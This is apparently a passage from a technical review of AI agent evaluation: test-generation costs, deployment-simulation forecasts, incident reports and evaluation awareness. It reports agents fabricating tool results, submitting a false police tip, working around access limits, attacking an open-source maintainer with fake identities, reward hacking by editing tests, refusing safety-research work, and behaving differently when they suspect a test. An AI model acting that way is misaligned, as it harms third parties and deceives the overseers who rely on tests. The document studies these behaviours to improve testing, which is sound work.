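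### Whether the test writer shares the agent's blind spots

ProbeAgent uses one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to build the tests, review them, explain the failures and judge whether they recur. If that model doesn't account for payments that succeed without a confirmation, it is unlikely to write a test for this case or to catch the omission in review. A tested agent built on the same model might mishandle the same case, and the tests would probably miss it.

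The 638 rejections show that a second session of the same model can find many errors that the first one made. But the reviewer judges only the tests that the builder proposes, so its review does not identify missing tests.

There is some evidence that related agents share weaknesses. Nine pairs of configurations differed only in the model version or only in the surrounding software. Four of these pairs had at least one group of failures in common, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. The related pairs had also started from the same four tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

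Human judgments support the accuracy of ProbeAgent's failure descriptions more than the coverage of its tests. Two people accepted 90% of its descriptions for 30 failures and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. These results provide little evidence about failures that ProbeAgent never found. Li and colleagues see the same imbalance across the field, where researchers have established ways to check that a generated environment is correct but have done much less to measure its diversity, complexity and fidelity.

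The ProbeAgent experiments used only one builder, so they cannot settle whether the builder and the agent share blind spots. Researchers could test this directly by having models from several companies write tests for the same agent, then comparing the failures that people confirm. Until someone does, it is safer to use a builder from a different company than the agent's model, and to combine its tests with rule-based ones. RandomWorld, for example, builds chains of tools by choosing randomly among compatible types, so the chains do not depend on what a model would think of.

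### What agent evaluations cost

Running the agent usually costs more than building the environment. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the costs of putting one agent through all the tasks of a benchmark once:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
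| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA (general questions that need web searches) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

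These costs are mostly for a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face's article estimates that eight attempts would raise the $40,000 bill to about $320,000, but eight are still too few to find occasional mistakes reliably. A 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 5% of attempts requires 59 attempts, which would raise the cost of the same evaluation to about $2.4 million.

Ndzomga found that testers can drop 44% to 70% of the tasks and still rank agents in nearly the same order. The method keeps only tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, because a result is most informative about overall ability when success and failure are equally likely. This makes it a poor way to look for rare failures, since the filter would remove a task such as a refund with a lost confirmation that agents handle correctly 95% of the time.

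Stopping runs early also saves money, but it can hide what an agent is able to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that modest limits on computation seemed to understate models' abilities in cybersecurity tasks. In failure testing, stopping early also misses any mistakes the agent would have made later in the run.

Most published cost figures leave out labor. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, and that the shared software they built for this work reduced the time to hours.

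### A worked budget

A test costs roughly the number of conditions times the number of runs per condition times the price per run, plus the cost of building the environments and of human review.

ProbeAgent's records provide a realistic size for a run. In 936 runs, the tested agents read 365 million tokens and wrote 7.3 million, an average of 390,000 and 7,800 per run. OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6 Astra in fall 2026 were $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so such a run costs

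0.39 × $10 + 0.0078 × $50 ≈ $4.29.

With GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10, it costs 86 cents. With GPT-6 Luna, at 10 and 50 cents, it costs about 4 cents.

Suppose a tester wants to run 100 conditions 60 times each, since it takes about 60 runs to catch a failure that occurs in 5% of them. At AutoEnv's success rate, 100 usable environments take about 154 attempts at $4.12 each. Assume that a reviewer who costs $80 an hour spends half an hour on each environment and 15 minutes on each of 200 reported failures.

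| Item | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 runs | $25,700 | $5,100 | $260 |
| Building 100 environments | $630 | $630 | $630 |
| Reviewing the environments | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Reviewing 200 reported failures | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $34,300 | $13,700 | $8,900 |

Human review makes up about a quarter of the total cost with Astra and 90% with Luna. A developer cannot choose the cheaper model just to save money, because they have to test the model that customers will get.

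The same 6,000 runs could instead cover 3,000 conditions with two repetitions each. This would be better at finding conditions under which the agent nearly always fails, but reviewing every environment would cost $120,000. The tester would have to review only a sample, or only the environments in which the agent fails. Reviewing only the failures would miss checkers that wrongly pass the agent, so the tester would also need to review some of the passing tests.

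The price per run is the least certain figure. ProbeAgent ran 15 configurations on a fixed set of environments, and their average input ranged from 112,000 to 3.49 million tokens per run. At Astra's input price, that is $1.12 to $34.90 per run, so the 6,000 runs would cost between about $7,000 and $209,000, excluding output tokens. The configuration that used the fewest input tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 with an agent program called Terminus 2, used 19.8 million per run on a different set of tasks. A small pilot on the real tasks is therefore a better guide to the price than any published average.

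OpenAI charges 90% less for input it has already stored, which makes long runs less expensive because they resend much of the same text to the model at every step. If 80% of the input qualifies for this discount and the tester pays OpenAI's higher rate for storing the rest, an Astra run costs about $1.70 instead of $4.29. As a rough check, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measured $0.82 per task for Astra at its lowest reasoning effort and up to about four times as much at other settings.

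OpenAI also discounts the newer GPT-6.2 models by 30% or 40% for requests that can wait up to two or eight hours. The discount suits a model that reviews finished logs. It is less practical for the agent itself because each step depends on the last, so a run with 20 steps could take 40 hours even with the shorter wait.

Any such budget soon goes out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). GPT-6 Luna then cost half that. Prices at the top of the range rose, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in September that Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did at the time. The budget also leaves out the cost of making simulated tools respond as the real services do.

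### Random and targeted testing

None of these studies measured whether targeted tests find failures in software agents using fewer resources than random tests. ProbeAgent had no random baseline, and it reported token use for the tested agents but not for the model that built and reviewed the tests.

The cost per failure can be roughly estimated for one side of the comparison. The breakdown for 16 configurations lists 720 failures, and their logged runs used 365 million input tokens. This works out to about half a million input tokens per recorded failure, or $5.60 at Astra's prices with output tokens included, although the two records may not cover exactly the same runs. The cost per confirmed weakness must be much higher, because it includes building and reviewing the tests, and only 20 explanations recurred strongly.

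The closest measured comparison is still Uesato and colleagues' work on simulated driving and walking, where a failure predictor cut total search time by a factor of at least 27. Their predictor chose among starting conditions that cost almost nothing to generate. A software tester who pays for a model to write each new environment, and for a person to check it, would save less.

The refund example shows where most of the saving comes from. At $4.29 per run, the average cost of finding the first double payment is:

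| How the test loses confirmations | Average runs to the first double payment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| As often as the real service | 20,000 | $85,800 |
| In half the runs, through domain randomization | 40 | $172 |
| In every run, because the tester targets it | 20 | $86 |

Adding lost confirmations to the randomized settings saves more than $85,000. Targeting them afterwards saves another $86, about the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time. Targeting would save more if the randomizer had hundreds of settings and the failure needed a rare combination of them. If random tests already produce a condition often, targeting it may save less than the targeted test costs to build.

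To compare random and targeted variants for a particular agent, a tester could split the testing budget evenly between them and have people confirm the failures without knowing which method produced them. The comparison should count distinct weaknesses, because a targeted search can easily find the same one many times.

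## Observation of deployed systems: forecasts and incident reports

People wrote the test environments described so far or generated them with rules or language models, though a few include details from real logs. A company that already runs an agent can also test a new version on its logs. The logs contain conditions that nobody had to imagine, and these appear about as often as they do in deployment.

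### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
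3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix the instructions for a set of graders, language models that each look for one kind of misbehavior, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Let *r*(X → Y) be the rate of a misbehavior when model X continues conversations that began with model Y, and *r*(X) the actual rate once X is deployed. The forecast for *r*(X) is *r*(X → Y).

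Because the sample already follows real use, the tester can estimate each rate with a simple count, without the weights that a randomized test needs. However, the sample includes only situations that users of the old model happened to create.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The accuracy figures therefore apply to ordinary chat, not to agents working inside companies.

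### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The table shows five of them, as rates per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
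| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI usually judges this with difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them. In 13 cases, both deployment simulation and the difficult prompts yielded a prediction and the real rate of misbehavior changed at least 1.5-fold. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts showed no difference between models and so predicted no change. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, deployment simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

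Adversarial testing with prompts selected for difficulty can reveal weaknesses, but a model that improves on those prompts may still get worse in ordinary use.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did better than this in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The score for a forecast *p*, when *K* of *N* real responses show the misbehavior, was

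−[ *K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*) ] / *N*,

where lower is better. Common misbehaviors have the most influence on the average. Without fabricated facts, where the forecast was much too low, deployment simulation would have had the better average. However, it also owed much of its success to a single category, false statements about tools.

Deployment simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine that changed less, where assuming no change already gives a small error. The larger changes matter most to a tester looking for new failures, because assuming no change gives no warning of them.

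The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence somewhat. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. The results above use the second set, with later corrections. The figures on direction also include earlier models, for which the whole analysis was retrospective. The first forecasts did not significantly outperform either the assumption of no change (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

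The same graders produced both the forecasts and the real rates. If a grader overlooks a misbehavior in both, the forecast will look accurate.

### Where the errors came from

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low, and using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been more accurate.

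An error can arise because the old conversations differ from the new model's, or because the simulated environment responds differently from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The forecast divided by the real rate is then the product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [ *r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ *r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4) ].

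The first ratio on the right measures the effect of using older conversations. The second measures environment fidelity, which is how closely the simulated environment's responses match those of the real one. This second ratio would equal 1 if fidelity were perfect.

Poor fidelity caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so poor fidelity must account for a factor of at least 8 (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software that ran the model in the simulation and the version serving real users. The two ratios can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

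This finding should concern anyone who builds a test environment from scratch. Even with real users' messages and OpenAI's own models, differences in the surrounding system caused far larger errors than using old conversations did.

For the typical misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain part of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think it might have been better to use the most recent ones.

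### Simulating a coding agent's tools

An agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the very harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and replayed them with the newer GPT-5.5 as the agent. The simulator had four aids:

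- the record of the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same call, including a temporary outage
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands that needed no outside service
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. Guessing would give 50%.

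A plausible result can still be wrong, and a judge built on the same model as the simulator may share its blind spots. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself provides more direct evidence, since it produced misbehavior at rates similar to those in real use. The study also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 but does not compare them with that model's real use. The original record is less useful when the new model takes different actions from the old one, which is also when it is likely to fail in a new way.

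For the refund agent, the simulator could use the original record to repeat a real timeout. But the record might not show whether the refund went through, because the old agent may never have checked. If a more careful agent did check, and the simulator returned a made-up result showing no refund, the agent would reasonably send the refund again. The test would then record a double refund that the simulator had caused.

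### Which failures a replay can find

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. Williams and colleagues checked how recognizable the replayed conversations were by having GPT-5.2 label records of its own work as real use or as a test. It correctly labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labeled 5.38% of the real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of the replayed ones.

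Replays can also reveal kinds of misbehavior nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. It was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in these releases. They later simulated that release and found that their automatic search would have caught the behavior. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior.

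A randomized test could easily have included the conditions for calculator hacking, which are a browser and a question that involves arithmetic. Detecting the behavior is harder because the answer may be correct, so the checker has to compare what the model did with what it led the user to believe.

Replay still cannot reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of a million would probably miss. They suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in importance sampling.

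The double refund, at 1 in 20,000, is common enough to find, and logs can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Among a million logged refunds, about 1,000 will have lost their confirmation to timeouts that really happened, rather than ones a designer made up. If a tester replays only those refunds, and the simulator handles the payments correctly, 59 replays give a 95% chance of seeing a double refund.

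Testers cannot learn from old logs how users will behave once an agent has a new tool or ability, and outside testers usually have no access to logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less. Nobody has yet shown that a public collection works as well for agents with tools.

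### Unintended actions on real websites

Readers of incident reports can list the conditions behind each failure and check whether a randomizer would have produced them. Three groups of incidents reported in 2026 occurred during tests that reached real websites or people, by design or by mistake. They are not strictly deployment-only failures, but they show how agents behaved under real conditions that the testers had not prepared for.

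On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the website contained no description.

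The failure required an open-ended task, a gap in the rules and a form that the agent should have left alone. The test produced this combination by drawing its pages at random from the real web. Gur and colleagues' generated websites could not have produced it, because their agents earned points for filling in forms and no form was off limits.

The random pages exposed the failure, but the checking was too slow. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Because the pages were real, the mistake also reached real people. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

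Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of a page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

In the last two kinds of case, an obstacle blocked the agent's goal. Test harnesses such as *Bench2Robust* already create obstacles to see whether the agent finds another way to finish. In Anthropic's cases, however, the agent failed by working around the obstacle. A randomizer therefore needs to include both faults, which an agent may work around, and restrictions, which it must respect, and the checker has to distinguish between them.

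### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The safety filters that protect released models were off, as is usual in such exercises.

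A randomizer would sometimes have to give the agent a false description of its environment to include this condition. This is feasible, since Fu and colleagues' generator deliberately puts false details into the guides it writes. But the testers believed their description, so they had little reason to test what would happen if it were wrong. They could test this safely by simulating an outside world that the agent is told doesn't exist and recording any attack on it.

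A correct description of the systems might not have prevented the offensive actions. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still took offensive actions.

It is also hard to calculate failure rates from these incident reports. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The resulting ratio of about 1 in 47,000 isn't the failure rate of a connected agent, because the total includes runs that never reached the internet. A single incident can also span several runs, as when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

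The review had also missed a set of connected runs, one of which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

AISI tests how well models can attack computer networks, partly to learn what criminals could do with such models. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, where the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

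In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Several conditions were present, and a randomizer would include some more readily than others:

| Condition | Would a randomizer include it? |
|---|---|
| Safety filters off | Easily, as an on/off setting |
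| A very hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made seem impossible | Often not, because many generators discard tasks that seem impossible |
| No rule against deceiving people or using the internet for more than downloads | Only if the designers vary the rules |
| Real people and projects within reach | Not if it simulates only the target network |
| A long run in which a summary replaced the earlier record | Only if run length is one of the settings |

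The second row shows a drawback of discarding impossible tasks. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. Testers can keep such tasks if they score only whether the agent causes harm, not whether it succeeds.

Finding the combination of conditions that triggers the failure would not take many runs. Suppose a randomizer includes simulated strangers, a very hard task and missing rules, each independently in half the runs, so that all three occur together in 1 run in 8. If Mythos 5 misbehaves in 9 of every 43 such runs and never otherwise, 113 runs in total give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. Deciding to simulate people outside the target network and to record what happens to them is the difficult part. AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual data transfers, not because of the test's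 results.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested which information would have stopped the attack. They took the record of the most serious run up to just before the agent submitted the malicious code, condensed it into a summary, as is normal in long runs, and resumed the task with simulated tools. In some versions, they added to the summary as many as 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

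Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs where the summary included all 16 facts. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. In this case, a rule changed the agent's behavior far more than facts about the situation did, so varying the rules may be one of the most useful things a randomizer can do.

A test has to let the agent act, because the agent's answers to questions can be misleading. Once about four of the facts were added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued attacking when it resumed the task. Five of the other models tested showed the same inconsistency, mostly to a lesser degree.

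### Generating new tests from the incident

Järviniemi and colleagues then used an automated process to write 100 varied scenarios with the same basic conditions. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge and gave the agent simulated access to outsiders' software projects. The share of runs in which an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider was:

| Model | Share of runs |
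|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

At a rate of 60% per run, the generator would reproduce this failure at least once in four runs with 97% probability. But the researchers built the generator after the incident had shown them which conditions to use.

Some of the low rates offer only limited reassurance. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the main reason in their recorded reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm to others. They might attack more often where attacking is easier, so tests should also randomize how difficult it is to attack. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for its record in 153 of 200 runs, which cut those runs short.

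The other results are harder to interpret because some models recognized the test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real tools. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models improved or merely recognized the test.

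### The limits of hindsight

Once an incident report has named the conditions behind a failure, it is much easier to say that a randomizer could have included them than to know whether a designer would have thought of them beforehand. For example, anyone would add lost confirmations to the randomizer's settings after seeing one lead to a double refund.

A condition present during a failure may not have contributed to it. AISI points out that Mythos 5 sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts cannot fully explain its behavior. Replaying a run with one detail changed gives better evidence about causes, but only for a simulated version of the incident.

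The reports cover only failures that someone noticed, and the delayed discovery of the false tip suggests that others may remain undiscovered. Some reports also leave out details for good reason. Anthropic did not name the organizations affected by the October cases, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, but this omission makes it harder for others to recreate the conditions.

These incidents also cannot show how often agents would do the same in ordinary use. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic considers the behavior in its four security incidents unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

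A fairer test of randomizers would start before the incidents, as OpenAI's forecasts did. A developer could publish a randomizer's settings and scoring rules when it releases an agent. For each incident reported later, an outside reviewer would judge whether the randomizer could have produced all the conditions involved and whether the checker would have counted the result as a failure. The share of incidents that meet both criteria would measure the test's real-world coverage.

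## Experiments on whether agents can tell a test from real use

In the scenarios based on AISI's July incident, GPT-6 Astra usually noticed that its tools were simulated. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test, or its reasoning that it is in one. It can cause tests to miss failures, even when the tests are varied.

Suppose the refund agent looks up earlier payments whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise resends refunds without checking. A tester could randomize the timeouts, customers and tools for a million runs and never see a double payment if something in every run made the agent suspect a test. None of the runs would include the condition that triggers the failure, which is the agent's belief that it is in real use.

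### How the belief changes behavior

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave four models identical prompts in six languages and varied only a short note before each prompt. Telling the models that the conversation was a scored safety test changed their behavior on harmful requests more than five times as much as telling them that their responses were logged.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked o3's reasoning about being tested through part of its training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included none. OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well mainly because it expects monitoring may behave badly where it expects none.

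Unrealistic tests can exaggerate a problem as well as hide it, because a model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes misbehaves even after reasoning that its environment is contrived, typically because it takes the situation for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that models became more honest and less deceptive when researchers rewrote test prompts to resemble real use.

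Testers cannot remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested by telling it that it is in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told this still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%.

### Cues from the environment and from the task

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of cues that can make an agent suspect a test. Environment-driven cues come from a poor simulation, such as a user who behaves oddly or a tool that contradicts its earlier results. Task-driven cues come from the situation the agent is put in, such as a rare chance to do serious damage. For the refund agent, a payment service that always replies in exactly one second is an environment cue, and an unguarded chance to move a million dollars is a task cue. A test for double refunds should be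 easier to disguise than a test for theft, because a lost confirmation is an ordinary event.

Removing the cues that reveal a test can also remove the conflict it is meant to study. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt to disguise scenarios in which an agent could switch off its own oversight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, gave the original scenarios a 0.90 to 0.98 probability of being tests. An automated editor then lengthened the scenarios, softened the dilemmas and added typos. The probability fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with mostly 0.10 to 0.35 for real prompts. Claude's most frequent reason, given in 97% of cases, was a direct contradiction between its instructions. The test needed that contradiction. When the editor no longer had to preserve it, Claude stopped taking the scenarios for tests.

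Task cues are less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in deployment. Souly and colleagues point out that the model would then be just as suspicious in real use, so the test would still represent its behavior there. Models do suspect real users of testing them, at least occasionally. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real conversations, each model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 1% of its responses.

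### Ordinary tasks and sabotage scenarios

Souly and colleagues measured the two kinds of cue separately. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, simulates both the user and the tools for the model under test. To make the simulation more realistic, they copied the instructions, tools and message patterns of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

They then took records of AISI staff's own work with Claude Code, summarized the tasks and ran them again in the simulation. Each model saw a real record and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the test. Most models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62%. When the task was the same, the models could barely tell the simulation from real use.

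In the same simulation, all the models compared could still distinguish real use from scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research. Their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes. Without being asked, Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test in 12.7% of these scenarios, or 17.1% when it reasoned first. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 or GPT-5. They acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when AISI's researchers asked for help with their actual work. Two refusals are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a test can reveal how a model behaves in real use even if the model can tell it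 is a test.

### Real instructions, tools and code

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real deployment resources. In each audit, a coding agent was told to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. An agent that changed the tests anyway was reward hacking, meaning it earned a good result without doing the intended work.

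A judge model measured realism by comparing each audit with real conversations, one pair at a time. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picked the audit as the real conversation. If the judge could not tell an audit from real use, the win rate would be about 50%.

Using real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% across 50 audits, ten in each of five scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Either suspicion has little effect on this behavior, or the audits were still too recognizable, since the judge identified them in about two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behavior only when it is more than 99% confident about its situation. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty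 was large.

Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the agent could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with the original scenario. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and real materials then added only 4.3 points.

Kissane and colleagues also had the judge, Sonnet 4.5, compare real conversations with one another, and it rated those with harmful requests as the least realistic. A low win rate can therefore reflect an unusual task rather than a flaw in the simulation.

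### Real deployment software

In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, replaced the imitation of a coding agent's software with the software itself. They ran each model inside its own company's program (Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI) and intercepted the messages between program and model, so that the auditor still controlled what the model read. The test used 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each, and each model judged its own audits:

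| Model | Realism win rate with Petri alone | With real software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and the models mentioned tests about as often as before. Authentic software does not make the user or the task more believable.

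In a second method, critique refinement, another copy of the model under test criticizes a draft of each auditor action, and the auditor revises it. The copy then compares the versions and picks the one that looks most like real use. With four drafts revised twice each, the win rate over 149 scenarios rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

Further results show why testers should not rely on what a model says about its situation. In a longer version of the refinement, Opus 4.7's score for mentioning a test fell from 19% to under 1%, but it could still pick out the audit in 89% of pairs when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spontaneous remarks as a lower bound on recognition and the pairwise comparison as closer to an upper bound, because it is easier for a model to identify a test when it knows that one of two records is a test than to raise the possibility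 itself.

They also repeated AISI's experiment with ordinary tasks, using the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method on its own reached a win rate of 20%. Models from 2025 had found AISI's simulation nearly indistinguishable from real use. The two studies used different real sessions and methods, so the comparison is rough, but testers cannot assume that a simulation that was convincing a year ago is still convincing.

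### What realistic tests find

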